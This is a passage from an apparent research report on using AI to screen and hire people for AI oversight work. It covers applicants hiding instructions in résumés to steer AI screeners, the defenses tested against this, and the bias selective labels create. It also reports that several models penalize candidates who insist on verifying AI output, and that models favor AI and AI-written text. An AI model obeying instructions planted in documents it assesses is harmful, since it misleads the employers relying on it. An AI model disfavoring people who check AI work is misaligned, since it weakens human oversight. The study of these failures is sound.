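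The advantage shrinks as more candidates add the text, and in the equal pool it fell toward zero once about eight of the ten had done so. Part of this decline is arithmetic. If eight candidates cheat and all finish above the other two, they gain only one place each on average, while the other two drop four. The study didn't measure what happened to candidates who left their résumés alone, so the decline doesn't show that widespread cheating is harmless to them.

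Baxi and colleagues tested no defenses, and their two models are not among the strongest now available. Roy and colleagues tested four other models and found that, without defenses, three often followed instructions in a résumé. They report that suitable controls can cut compliance from about 96% to below 6%. The simplest control is a warning to the model that the résumé is material to assess and that any instructions in it carry no authority. An employer can also put markers around the résumé, replace every space in it with a special character so that the model can distinguish it from the employer's own text, or encode it.

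No control worked best for every model. A warning alone stopped every attempt on GPT-OSS-120B. MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro followed the applicant's instructions much less often when the warning came with the special character, but Nemotron-3-Ultra still followed them. Roy and colleagues used a fixed set of attacks, and an applicant who can keep revising the text may succeed more often. An employer therefore has to test its own screener with attacks before relying on it.

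These controls also do little to counter self-praise. A sentence calling the candidate exceptional is ordinary in a cover letter, yet it moved the candidate up four places in DeepSeek-V3.2's ranking. Baxi and colleagues suggest giving less weight to free-form self-promotion and reviewing applications near the cut-off again. Scoring specific qualifications would help reduce the weight given to self-promotion.

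### Work tests that a model can pass

A work test should be harder to fake than a letter, as long as the candidate does the work. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume describes how Anthropic learned this from its own models. The company needed engineers who could make code run faster on AI chips, so Hume designed a take-home test that gave candidates four hours to speed up a program on a simulated chip. They could use AI tools as they would at work. More than 1,000 people have taken the test since early 2024, and dozens of them now work at Anthropic. Several of the company's best engineers came straight from undergraduate study and had little else on paper to recommend them.

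By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have done better by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then outperformed almost everyone. Hume found the point where Opus 4 began to struggle, made that the start of a new version and cut the time limit to two hours. The new version lasted several months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour. By the end of the second hour, it had matched the best human result, which came from someone who relied heavily on Claude 4.

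Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume decided against it, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and partly because people still contribute something when they work with AI, and a test should be able to detect that contribution. Asking candidates to beat Claude's score was no better, because Claude works so fast that a person trying to steer it would mostly be catching up, and the best strategy might be just to watch.

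Hume next tried a harder problem from real work at Anthropic, but Claude solved that too, probably because engineers have written a lot about similar problems. Puzzles that used a tiny and very odd set of programming instructions finally worked. Opus 4.5 failed the puzzle Hume tried it on, and candidates' early scores matched the quality of their past work. Hume writes, "The replacement works because it simulates novel work." But the puzzles look less like the job than the earlier tests did, and newer models have since overtaken Opus 4.5.

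This is a serious loss for newcomers, since a realistic test was the best chance for people with few credentials to show what they could do. It also matters for oversight. According to Hume, Anthropic's performance engineers now spend their time on work such as difficult debugging and figuring out how to verify that systems are correct, which is hard to test objectively in a couple of hours. Evaluators do similar work, and the tasks that are easiest to test tend to be the ones models already do well.

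Smaller employers have the same problem. *Engineering interviews in the era of agents*, from the AI research tool company Elicit, reports that Opus 4.5 solved a new take-home challenge almost immediately. Elicit now considers reviewing AI-written code an increasingly important skill, and its interviewers notice when a candidate lacks it.

An employer hiring evaluators could give candidates a transcript and a model's analysis of it, let them use any tools they like, and see whether they find the mistakes in the analysis. The employer should first run this test on several leading models and keep only the mistakes they miss. A candidate who finds those mistakes has shown an ability that those models lack, which is much of the reason for having a human overseer.

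### Impersonation

A candidate who polishes a letter or cheats on a take-home test still has to talk to an interviewer. Impersonation removes that check too. *Is Using AI in a Job Interview Cheating?* (Rumage, 2026) reports that tools that generate answers during live interviews are becoming more common. Elicit has met candidates who used AI to answer screening questions in real time, and others who used filters to change how they looked on video calls.

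These anecdotes don't show how often impersonation succeeds. An employer that uses an AI interviewer may be especially exposed, because one model could be interviewing another with no human present. Some oversight jobs also involve access to unreleased models, so an impostor could be a security threat as well as a bad hire. Proctored or in-person tests are the obvious remedy.

### What AI developers allow

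Fortune (2025) reported in February that Anthropic asked applicants for every job not to use AI assistants during the application process. By July the company had changed this policy. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) tells applicants to write their own first draft and then allows them to refine it with Claude. They may also use Claude to prepare for interviews, but not in take-home tests or live interviews unless Anthropic says so. Anthropic says it doesn't let Claude make hiring decisions, but it does use Claude to identify people to approach about jobs, which affects who gets considered.

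Google DeepMind has a similar rule. Applicants can prepare with AI but shouldn't use it in live interviews or interview tasks unless told otherwise. OpenAI's *Interview guide* describes take-home projects and technical tests but doesn't state a rule on AI.

Google itself is testing the opposite approach. *Google Is Testing a New Rule That Could Transform Job Interviews* (Shibu, 2026) describes a pilot in which candidates for some junior and mid-level software jobs in the United States may use an AI assistant during the interview. Digital Today reports that candidates have to find errors in existing code and improve its performance, and that interviewers assess how well they check the AI's output. This is closer to oversight work than most coding tests are, although Google designed it for software engineers.

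### Whether gaming selects against honesty

Oversight depends on honesty because much of the work is hard for others to check. An evaluator may have to report that a model failed a test everyone hoped it would pass. A rater who used a chatbot to take the qualifying test could also use it to do the ratings, and the developer would then unknowingly train its model on another model's opinions instead of a person's.

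A rule that an employer can't enforce may favor dishonest applicants. Suppose 30% of applicants pass a test unaided and 80% pass with AI, and one applicant in five ignores a ban on AI. Out of 100 applicants, 24 pass honestly and 16 pass by cheating. Cheaters are 20% of the applicants but 40% of those who pass. Later stages may catch some of them, as seems to have happened with the flagged applicants at MATS.

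If the employer lets everyone use AI, applicants gain nothing by cheating, and the share of passing applicants who are willing to cheat falls back to 20%. But the test may then reveal little about anyone's ability, which is the difficulty Hume had. An employer may have to choose between a test that rewards cheating and one that a model can pass, unless it can find tasks where people still improve on what the model does.

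Hardly any evidence shows whether this kind of selection happens. Galdin and Silbert measured whether workers finished their jobs, not whether they were honest about them. The experiments on self-preference and prompt injection used altered or invented applications, so the researchers had no applicants whose honesty they could measure. The argument is plausible, but nobody knows how large the effect is.

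Breaking an application rule may be a poor guide to how someone behaves at work. The rules differ between employers and can change within months, so some applicants will break them by mistake. Using a chatbot to write a cover letter against instructions is also much less serious than concealing a failed safety test. For red-teaming roles, an applicant who gets a hidden instruction past a screener has shown some of the skill the job requires, but red-teamers work with permission and report what they find. An employer that wants to see this skill could invite applicants to attack a practice screener.

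Some employers try to assess character directly. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews* describes a "culture interview" with questions about values and ethical dilemmas, in which Anthropic expects candidates to think critically about the company. This may well reveal how carefully someone thinks, but it is a weak test of honesty because a dishonest candidate can usually guess what the interviewer wants to hear. Checking candidates' claims against their performance seems more promising. The AI interviews at micro1 did this for technical skills, though some candidates who overstated their skills may not have meant to deceive anyone.

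## Whether hiring outcomes correct the screener or confirm it

Employers can see job performance only for the candidates who pass their screen, which is known as the selective-labels problem. They will often find out that they hired a weak or dishonest candidate, and can then tighten the screen, but because of this problem they almost never find out that they rejected a good one.

### Why a biased screen can look accurate

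In this invented example, 30% of applicants trained in AI would do the job well, as would 30% of those trained in other fields. The screener judges the AI-trained applicants fairly accurately but rejects all the others.

| | Applicants | Would do well | Hired | Hired and did well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in AI | 800 | 240 | 160 | 128 |
| Trained in another field | 200 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 160 | 128 |

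The employer sees that 128 of its 160 hires did well, a success rate of 80%. If the screener judged candidates from other fields just as accurately and by the same standard, it would pass another 40 people, of whom 32 would do well. The success rate would still be 80%, so the employer can't tell from that rate that the screener rejected all 60 good candidates from other fields.

Hiring outcomes tend to correct a screener that overrates some candidates. If it overrated people from a famous laboratory, the employer would hire many of them and see some struggle. But the employer doesn't see how rejected candidates would have performed, so outcomes tend not to correct a screener that underrates good candidates.

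Hiring one or two people from the rejected group may not be enough to correct the screener. If each has an 80% chance of doing well, there is a 36% chance that at least one of two will do badly. An employer that stopped hiring from the group after a bad result would have a record of failure for the group and would never collect the evidence to overturn it.

### Past decisions as the target

Some employers avoid the gap in performance data by training a classifier on past decisions to accept or reject, which exist for every applicant. But the classifier learns the earlier reviewers' preferences. If reviewers advanced 20% of good candidates trained in AI and 5% of equally good candidates from other fields, a classifier that predicts their decisions well has to rate the second group lower. It would also score better for doing so when tested on other past decisions.

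Training a model on data from current employees, as pymetrics did, has a similar weakness because those employees all passed an earlier selection. A screen can also inflate its own measured accuracy by filtering which candidates later reviewers see, as the MATS composite did.

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) describes two well-known cases. Amazon received wide criticism for a screening algorithm that penalized the word "women" on résumés, as in "captain of women's crew team". An audit of another screening model found that the two things it favored most were being named Jared and having played lacrosse in high school. Playing lacrosse may well have predicted who got hired in the past, perhaps because recruiters liked candidates from a certain social background.

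A prompted language model doesn't retrain itself on an employer's hires, so good or bad outcomes don't change its scores until somebody edits the prompt. The editor can reintroduce the preferences behind past hiring decisions, for example by adjusting the prompt until applicants who were hired before get high scores.

### An algorithm that tries unfamiliar candidates

Li and colleagues tested a different kind of algorithm, which sometimes chooses candidates in order to learn about them. They treat hiring as a "bandit" problem, named after slot machines. A gambler who doesn't know the odds has to divide the coins between the machine that has paid best so far (exploitation) and machines that might pay more (exploration).

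An ordinary hiring algorithm only exploits. It estimates each applicant's chance of success from past data and picks the highest. The exploring algorithm uses the most optimistic estimate that the data reasonably allow. In simplified form:

Score = estimated chance of success + bonus for uncertainty

Suppose a familiar type of candidate has an estimated 30% chance of success, give or take 2 points, and an unfamiliar type has a 25% chance, give or take 10. The ordinary algorithm ranks the familiar type higher. The exploring algorithm adds the margin of error to each estimate, which gives 32% and 35%, so it selects the unfamiliar type. As results come in, the uncertainty shrinks. If the unfamiliar type does succeed only 25% of the time, its score falls below 32% and the algorithm returns to the familiar type. If the unfamiliar type does better than expected, the algorithm selects more candidates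 of that type.

The researchers used 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a large American company. Its recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and about a tenth of the interviews led to a hire. The table compares the recruiters' choices with those the algorithms would have made. The hiring rates for the algorithms are estimates.

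| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Eventually hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

Li and colleagues conclude that a company can improve quality and diversity together, which is true when the exploring algorithm is compared with recruiters. But its estimated hiring rate was five percentage points lower than the ordinary algorithm's. Part of that drop may come from choosing some candidates in order to learn about them, which helps the company only if it uses what it learns.

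The study also has a selective-labels problem, because nobody knows how applicants who weren't interviewed would have done. In one of three approaches to this problem, Li and colleagues looked only at applicants who were interviewed. The algorithms' scores predicted which of them would be hired, while recruiters' apparent preferences hardly did. But recruiters might already have removed the worst applicants, which would make the recruiters look less skilled than they were.

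The researchers therefore estimated the missing outcomes from those of interviewed applicants with similar records. This works only if the data include everything important that recruiters saw. Recruiters did see a little more, such as a university's name when the data recorded only its rank.

The last check used the company's random assignment of applicants to recruiters, some of whom were stricter than others. Applicants chosen by strict recruiters did no better than those chosen by lenient ones, though they should have if the strict recruiters had been good at spotting talent. The three approaches have different weaknesses but all indicate that the algorithms would have chosen people more likely to be hired, so the result seems fairly solid.

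Li and colleagues measured a candidate's quality by whether the candidate was hired. The hiring team graded candidates on technical skill, communication and cultural fit, then voted. Through exploration, the algorithm could learn which unfamiliar candidates the team would like, but not whether those choices were good. The researchers had performance ratings and promotion data for only a few hires. In that group, the algorithms' scores tracked later performance better than a model of the recruiters' choices did, though the researchers call this evidence noisy.

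Exploration may be especially useful in AI safety because the skills the work requires keep changing. When Li and colleagues simulated changes to which applicants were promising, algorithms that explored learned about the changes more effectively than those that didn't.

Small numbers are the main obstacle. An organization that hires two people a year and reserves one hire in five for exploration will try only two unfamiliar candidates in five years. It also takes a real risk if one of them is its only evaluator. Work tests and fellowships are better ways to explore because they let an organization try more people, under supervision, before anything important depends on their work.

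### Whether reviewers correct a biased recommendation

A human reviewer could in principle correct the screener when the hiring data don't. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people in the United States, recruited online, who made 1,526 screening decisions. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Four candidates were qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Other participants had already rated the qualified candidates' work histories as about equally good. The researchers simulated the AI recommendations so that they could control the bias in them.

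The table shows the results for high-status jobs. "Favored" means that participants chose both White candidates and only one of the others.

| Recommendation | AI favored White candidates | Participants favored White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias toward White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias toward White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
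| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants copied the AI's moderate bias almost exactly and resisted its severe bias only slightly, and the results for low-status jobs were similar. For high-status jobs, participants were 44.6% less likely to favor White candidates when the AI recommended only non-White candidates than when they had no recommendation. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor often followed them.

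The 90% figure is easy to misread because every shortlist in the analysis contained two candidates from one group and one from the other. White candidates could therefore fill at most two-thirds of the places. Severe bias in their favor raised their share from about 50% to 63%.

The candidates were also equally good, so following the AI didn't lower the quality of the shortlist. A participant with no reason to prefer either group might sensibly have used the recommendation to break a tie. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would catch an obvious mistake. Most participants were not professional recruiters, although hiring experience didn't seem to affect the results.

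The experiment still gives reason to doubt human review, because the hidden preferences that matter in oversight hiring are likely to affect close calls. When two candidates are both good, recommending either one looks reasonable. A reviewer who works through one file at a time won't see the bias, because it becomes visible only when someone compares many decisions.

Wilson and colleagues cite several other experiments, including *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (2022), with mixed results on whether people amplify or reduce an AI's bias. They also cite evidence that people are less likely to over-rely on AI when a task is easy, which gives some support to letting models remove only clearly weak applications.

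Training might help with known biases. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype, though no single comparison was statistically significant. The University of Washington (2025) suggests companies could include such tests in hiring training. But a reviewer won't learn from a test about race that the model marks down people who question AI.

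The design of the software can also encourage people to defer to its assessments. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources*, a July 2026 investigation of two recruitment platforms, found that the algorithm's assessment appeared by default. It also found that the same CV got different scores on different attempts, so recruiters who followed the score were basing their decisions partly on chance.

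When reviewers defer to the screener, their decisions no longer check it independently. Suppose a reviewer working alone would agree with the screener 60% of the time. If the reviewer accepts the recommendation in half the cases and judges the rest independently, agreement rises to 80%. The employer may take the higher agreement as evidence that the screener is accurate, and a classifier trained on the reviewer's decisions would relearn the screener's preferences.

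Managers in Hoffman, Kahn and Li's study made worse hires when they overrode a job test, so ignoring every recommendation isn't the solution. In a Brookings commentary, members of Wilson's team argue that rules requiring a human in the loop are not enough because people can't adequately identify and remove the bias that reaches them.

### AI interviewers that recruit AI trainers

People whose judgments train AI models often have to pass an AI interview first. Besides technical staff, micro1 recruits experts to rate models' answers and evaluate models. According to micro1's *Sourcing, vetting, and training experts*, applicants for this work answer basic questions about things like pay, then share their webcam and screen during the AI interview. They also do a sample of the rating or writing work, which software scores. The applicants human recruiters select take training courses and undergo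 a background check.

micro1 advertises more than 100,000 applications a month in one place and 250,000 candidates screened a month in another, and says it chooses the "top 1%". On a later page, it says it needed to hire more than 1,400 experts in a single month. These are marketing claims, but the practice is clearly widespread at the company.

Mercor, a larger competitor, also uses AI to interview candidates. Fortune (2026) reports that people apply and then take an interview tailored to their field, for jobs that pay $10 to $150 an hour. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reports that Mercor places tens of thousands of experts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Felicis, an investment firm with a stake in Mercor, says the company built its system to process résumés, interview people and "accurately decide who to hire" without human help. Felicis's profile of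 Mercor offers no evidence that these decisions are accurate.

#### Reported fraud

Several reported problems at Mercor involve people its interview didn't catch or wasn't designed to catch. Forbes' *Mercor's 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026) reports that the manager of Mercor's Anthropic account recruited a brother and father as "experts" and sent them hundreds of thousands of dollars in supposed bonuses. Mercor fired the manager, recovered the money and said no customer lost any. Employees also suspected that North Korean operatives had used stolen credentials to get past identity checks. A former employee told Gazetteer SF that irregular bonus payments had been an open secret among early staff for most of 2025, until a new hire reported them. The company said its founders hadn't known.

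Raters also cheat after they get the job. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom worked for Mercor. One said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught using AI to do the work. Reviewers look for signs such as repetitive wording and very fast completion, but they are not allowed to use AI detectors, which an internal document calls unreliable. Mercor says it removes people from a project as soon as it confirms that they used AI.

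These accounts show that passing a skills interview doesn't guarantee honest work. Most come from anonymous workers, so they don't establish how common cheating is.

#### Whether the interviews narrow the feedback

The idea that AI interviews narrow the range of feedback that models receive is only a conjecture. For it to be true, the interviewer would have to favor a particular outlook as well as skill, that outlook would have to affect how people rate answers, and the effect would have to persist despite the developer's instructions and quality checks. For the narrowing to reinforce itself, a model trained with those ratings would also have to conduct later interviews.

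Even then, the bias might level off. Suppose the interviewer's original preference shifts raters' choices by 10 percentage points, and training passes half of any shift on to the next interviewer. The total would approach 20 points (10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on). It would keep growing only if training passed on the whole shift or amplified it. The effect would probably be weaker for developers that use several recruitment companies or other kinds of training data.

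Interviews may also shape the models directly. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre summarizes lawsuits alleging that Mercor used recordings of candidates' interviews to train AI models. If this is true, even rejected applicants may influence later systems, though not necessarily the AI interviewer.

Rating companies are unusually well placed to test the conjecture because they hire many people and see their work quickly. They could temporarily hire some applicants the interviewer rejected and have them rate the same answers as the applicants it passed. They would need answers whose quality is known independently, because if they measured raters by how often they agree with their colleagues, a preference most raters shared would look like good judgment, and anyone who didn't share it would look like a bad rater.

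### Why oversight jobs give slow feedback

Customer-service employers learn within a month whether new staff have stayed, but an organization that hires AI evaluators may go years without a serious failure, even if it has hired badly.

Imagine two review teams that each receive one seriously flawed system a year. The better team misses 10% of the flaws and the worse one misses 30%. After five years, there is a 17% chance that the worse team has missed nothing, and a 41% chance that the better team has missed at least one. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence would take roughly 20 years, even if someone eventually discovered every miss.

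Failures are also hard to trace to one hire. If five people approved a system that failed, the cause may have been the person who read the key transcript, or it may have been a short deadline, a bad tool or a manager who ignored a warning. Tracing a failure to one rater is almost impossible. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst ones, but doubted that this made much difference because hundreds of others were rating too.

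Employers can use supervisors' ratings to assess hires without waiting for a failure. But a supervisor who values the traits the screener selects for may give the best ratings to the people it ranked highest, and careful evaluators may seem slow or difficult until one of their warnings proves right. By the time a failure reveals a bad appointment, the employer may have changed its screening model several times, so the lesson would apply to a screener it no longer uses.

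## Whether models favor candidates who trust AI

Employers get feedback on oversight hires so slowly that a screening model's preference could last for years. A preference against people who distrust AI would be especially harmful, because distrusting AI is part of an overseer's job. The main evidence for such a preference comes from Mao and colleagues, whose hiring tests on seven models compared candidates with identical qualifications.

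### Four versions of one candidate

The researchers began with 566 real résumés whose self-introductions didn't mention AI. GPT-4o rewrote each introduction in four ways, usually by adding a sentence or two, under instructions to keep the facts and approximate length. The trusting version expressed confidence in AI and automation. The skeptical version presented the candidate as someone who knew AI well but insisted on checking its output and leaving decisions to people. The neutral version described AI as an ordinary tool, and the fourth didn't mention AI.

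Each model then chose between two versions of the same person, presented in both orders. The score is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, so a version that wins 75% of the time and loses 25% scores 50. The table's last column comes from a separate test in which the two versions were of different people in the same occupation.

| Screening model | Trusting over neutral | Trusting over skeptical | Neutral over skeptical | No mention of AI over skeptical | Trusting over skeptical, different people |
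|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 15 | 51 | 46 | 9 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 81 | 79 | 13 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 55 | 62 | 54 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −34 | 56 | 81 | 58 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3 | 42 | 16 | 6 | 19 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −2 | 45 | 72 | 62 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 16 | 53 | 72 | 21 | 4 |

Every model preferred the trusting version to the skeptical one. But they didn't consistently prefer it to the neutral one, and Gemini 3 Flash clearly preferred the neutral one. The results therefore firmly show that the models penalize skepticism, but not that they reward trust.

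Comparing skeptics with candidates who didn't mention AI shows that the penalty works differently across models. GPT-4o gave a large bonus for mentioning AI in a trusting or neutral way (81 points over not mentioning it), and the skeptic mostly missed out on that bonus. Both Gemini models and Claude 4.5 Sonnet strongly preferred a candidate who never mentioned AI to a skeptic. Those three models are newer than GPT-4o, so the penalty on skepticism itself may have grown, but seven models are too few to establish a trend.

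The penalty may also come more from the candidate's stated doubts about AI than from the habit of checking work. GPT-4o's instructions for the neutral version described someone who keeps work traceable and reviews it routinely, and every model favored this version over the skeptical one. An applicant might avoid much of the penalty by describing verification as normal practice and leaving out general doubts about AI.

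### How much the penalty matters between real candidates

When two versions describe the same person, they differ in little except attitude, so even a slight preference can decide nearly every comparison. The test with different people better measures the size of the penalty. The researchers gave one candidate the trusting version and the other the skeptical version, then swapped them. If the same person won both times, attitude hadn't changed the outcome, so the result was in effect a tie.

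When the candidates were different people rather than versions of the same person, trusting candidates came out ahead by only 1 to 19 points. The skeptic still lost all 21 comparisons (against three rival versions in each of seven models), but some of the gaps are small enough to be noise. Mao and colleagues conclude that qualifications usually outweigh attitude. The ranking of the models by gap size also changed. Claude 3 Haiku had the smallest gap between trusting and skeptical versions of the same person, but by far the largest between different people.

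A small penalty can still affect who passes the screen. Suppose half of the applicants are skeptics, and scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width. The median model's 5-point penalty is about 0.09 standard deviations, so skeptics would make up about 46% of the top tenth. With Claude 3 Haiku's 19-point penalty, they would make up about 35%. The penalty matters more when candidates are closely matched. If scores varied half as much, skeptics would make up about 42% of the top tenth under the median model's penalty.

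### Weaknesses of the test

The test is poor evidence of how large the penalty would be in oversight hiring. The models saw only a self-introduction and the name of an occupation, with no job advertisement or work history. The occupations included chefs and fitness trainers but not evaluators or red-teamers. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning modes, which may matter because Karvonen and Marks found that asking some models to reason in writing removed a racial gap.

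GPT-4o wrote all the versions from strongly worded descriptions. The skeptic, for instance, considers human oversight "non-negotiable". Few real applicants would write that, and a recruiter might also find it odd in a chef's résumé. No recruiters judged the pairs, so it is unclear whether people would penalize the skeptics as much as the models did.

Any change of wording can also affect a model's answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in medical questions, and the model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. It changed its answer almost as often, 14.1% of the time, when they only paraphrased a sentence. They recommend comparing every targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about as many words.

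Mao and colleagues didn't include such a paraphrase or the original introduction. Random sensitivity to wording can't explain their main result, because it would push decisions in both directions, whereas the skeptic consistently lost. However, a sentence about manual verification may also suggest slow work, and the test can't distinguish a reaction to that from one to distrust of AI.

Nobody appears to have repeated the test on the models employers use in late 2026. Gao and colleagues found that racial bias reversed direction between model generations, so the penalty for candidates who are skeptical of AI may also have changed.

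### Separating merit from attitude

Mao and colleagues tried several prompts to remove the bias. In one, they told the model to disregard enthusiasm or skepticism about AI unless the job required it as a technical skill. In another, which they call Merit-Attitude Factorization, they asked for separate scores for skills, impact, professionalism and attitude to AI. Only the average of the first three scores decided the winner.

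The table shows the results for the two models they tested, again for versions of the same person.

| Model and prompt | Trusting over no mention of AI | Trusting over skeptical | No mention of AI over skeptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, standard | 81 | 81 | 13 |
| GPT-4o, disregard attitude | 4 | 59 | 82 |
| GPT-4o, separate scores | 14 | 54 | 63 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, standard | 51 | 56 | 58 |
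| Gemini 3 Flash, disregard attitude | −58 | 18 | 87 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, separate scores | 16 | 44 | 80 |

Both prompts greatly reduced the bonus for trusting AI, but they increased skeptics' disadvantage against candidates who didn't mention AI. With GPT-4o, that disadvantage rose from 13 points to 82 when the prompt told the model to disregard attitudes. Given the same instruction, Gemini 3 Flash favored candidates who didn't mention AI over both trusting and skeptical ones, so it may have penalized candidates for expressing any opinion about AI. Telling GPT-4o to act as a human HR expert changed little.

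Mao and colleagues suggest that a skeptic's remarks about human oversight may contain evidence of a real skill, which the separate scores then leave out. Ignoring that evidence would be a serious mistake when hiring for oversight roles, where much of the job is checking an AI system's work. An employer could instead add a criterion for verification and ask for evidence, such as an error the candidate found in a model's output. MATS did something loosely similar when it scored applicants on how they prioritized AI risks, but agreeing with a list of risks doesn't show that an applicant checks work carefully.

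### Whether skeptics make better reviewers

The penalty harms oversight only if the people it excludes would have been better at the job. In Mao and colleagues' board simulation, skeptics rejected far more of the flawed proposals than trusting members did, and they rejected hardly any sound ones. But the test was small. The approval rates imply that it used only 77 different proposals, 37 of them flawed, and showed each one twice, once as AI-written and once as human-written, for a total of 154.

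Each proposal was two or three sentences long. GPT-4o wrote the proposals, checked that the flaws were real, advised the boards and played the board members. The test therefore included only flaws that GPT-4o could recognize and left out the shared blind spots that matter most in oversight.

Skeptical boards also reacted to the label. They approved three of the 37 flawed proposals when these were labeled as written by an AI, but eight when they were labeled as written by a person. Part of their advantage may therefore have come from suspicion of AI rather than close reading. Trusting boards approved all 19 flawed proposals to hand decisions to AI agents, regardless of the label.

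The boards were also more uniform than those a biased screener would produce. With the penalties estimated above, a five-person team hired from the top tenth of candidates would have a skeptical majority about 43% of the time with the median model and 24% with Claude 3 Haiku, versus 50% with no penalty. Mao and colleagues didn't test mixed boards. If a screener excluded skeptics without favoring enthusiasts, many of the people hired would resemble the members of the neutral boards, which were nearly as lax as the trusting ones.

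There is also some evidence from people. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had written the figures and knew which were wrong. About a week earlier, 1,230 of the workers had answered questions about their attitudes to AI. Of these, the half with less favorable attitudes missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall. Attitude predicted performance better than demographics did.

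This supports the direction of the board result. But unlike in the simulated boards, skepticism had a noticeable drawback, because the skeptical workers rejected more correct figures. The task also favored suspicion, since four of the seven scored figures were wrong. If one figure in 100 were wrong, a habit of rejecting figures would cause many false alarms for every extra error caught.

Skepticism doesn't replace expertise either. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study caught 82% of simple mistakes, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of the errors that they needed to understand the reporting rules to catch. An employer that hired applicants based on skepticism alone could end up with reviewers who raise many objections but miss the difficult errors.

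### Possible explanations

#### A preference for AI

Models might favor AI itself and therefore people who trust it. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found signs of a preference for AI in 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. When the researchers asked for the five best options in investment, study, careers or startups, AI appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first. Recommending AI could be good advice, so they also tested the models' predictions against official data.

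The models overestimated salaries by 11.0% for AI jobs and by 3.5% for closely matched non-AI jobs. In another test, changing only the job title from a non-AI title to a related AI one raised the predicted salary by 10.2%, though the AI jobs actually paid only 2.7% more. The models also overestimated the number of degrees and other credentials awarded by AI programs by about 28% more than for similar computing programs.

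This is good evidence that current models overrate AI as a field, but it doesn't show that they favor people who trust AI. An evaluator who distrusts AI systems still has an AI job title, so this bias might help applicants from AI safety. It could hurt applicants from other fields, who may bring the most independent view.

Models seem to have a weaker preference for AI as a source of judgment. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, showed eight models from 2024 the track records of a human expert and an algorithm, one right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and had them bet on one. Most models chose the better predictor more often when it was the algorithm, even though they had rated human experts as more trustworthy. When Bo and colleagues repeated the tests in January 2026 on newer models, including GPT-5,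 the bets showed a much smaller and statistically borderline bias toward algorithms. But the newer models rated the algorithm above the human expert on trustworthiness more often than the older models had.

#### A preference for model-written text

In *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), models and people chose between two products, papers or films, one described by a person and the other by a model. The models chose products described by GPT-4 89% of the time, and people chose them 36% of the time. The human figures come from just 13 research assistants, and the models are old. In *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) points out that the descriptions weren't labeled by author, so the models may not have recognized which ones were written by AI.

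In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalyzed the same data to test whether models also favored their own text over other models' text. The extra preference was 1.9 percentage points, which could be chance, and is unlikely to be more than about 4. This suggests that the models prefer similar writing. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but the data are public. The result differs from the strong self-preference that Xu and colleagues reported for résumé summaries.

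This preference can't easily explain the skeptic penalty, since GPT-4o wrote all four versions of each introduction. In real hiring, though, it could add to the penalty. People who distrust AI are probably less likely to let a chatbot write their application, so they could lose points for their style as well as their opinions.

#### A reasonable inference about skill

Familiarity with AI is useful in many jobs, so some of the preference may be legitimate, as Mao and colleagues acknowledge. But GPT-4o also rewarded mentions of AI in résumés for chefs and fitness workers, jobs where AI skills should matter much less. Familiarity also doesn't explain why some models preferred a candidate who never mentioned AI to a skeptic who knew it well. Those models might have inferred that the skeptic would be slow or inflexible, which could be a fair concern in some jobs but usually not in safety evaluation.

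#### The language of the job market

The most likely explanation is that models have learned what successful applicants usually sound like. Job advertisements and career advice praise efficiency and new technology much more often than doubt. In Mao and colleagues' test, the models often described the winners as more "efficient" or "strategic", or as a better fit for modern workflows. The models were given no job advertisement, so they may have relied on this general picture of a good candidate. This would also explain why the neutral version did so well, since a practical remark about using AI sounds more professional than a strong opinion for or against it.

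The remarks about efficiency are only weak evidence that the penalty came from a general picture of a good candidate, because models' stated reasons can omit what affected a decision. Adding a job advertisement that asks for careful verification would test this better. If the explanation is right, the penalty should shrink or reverse.

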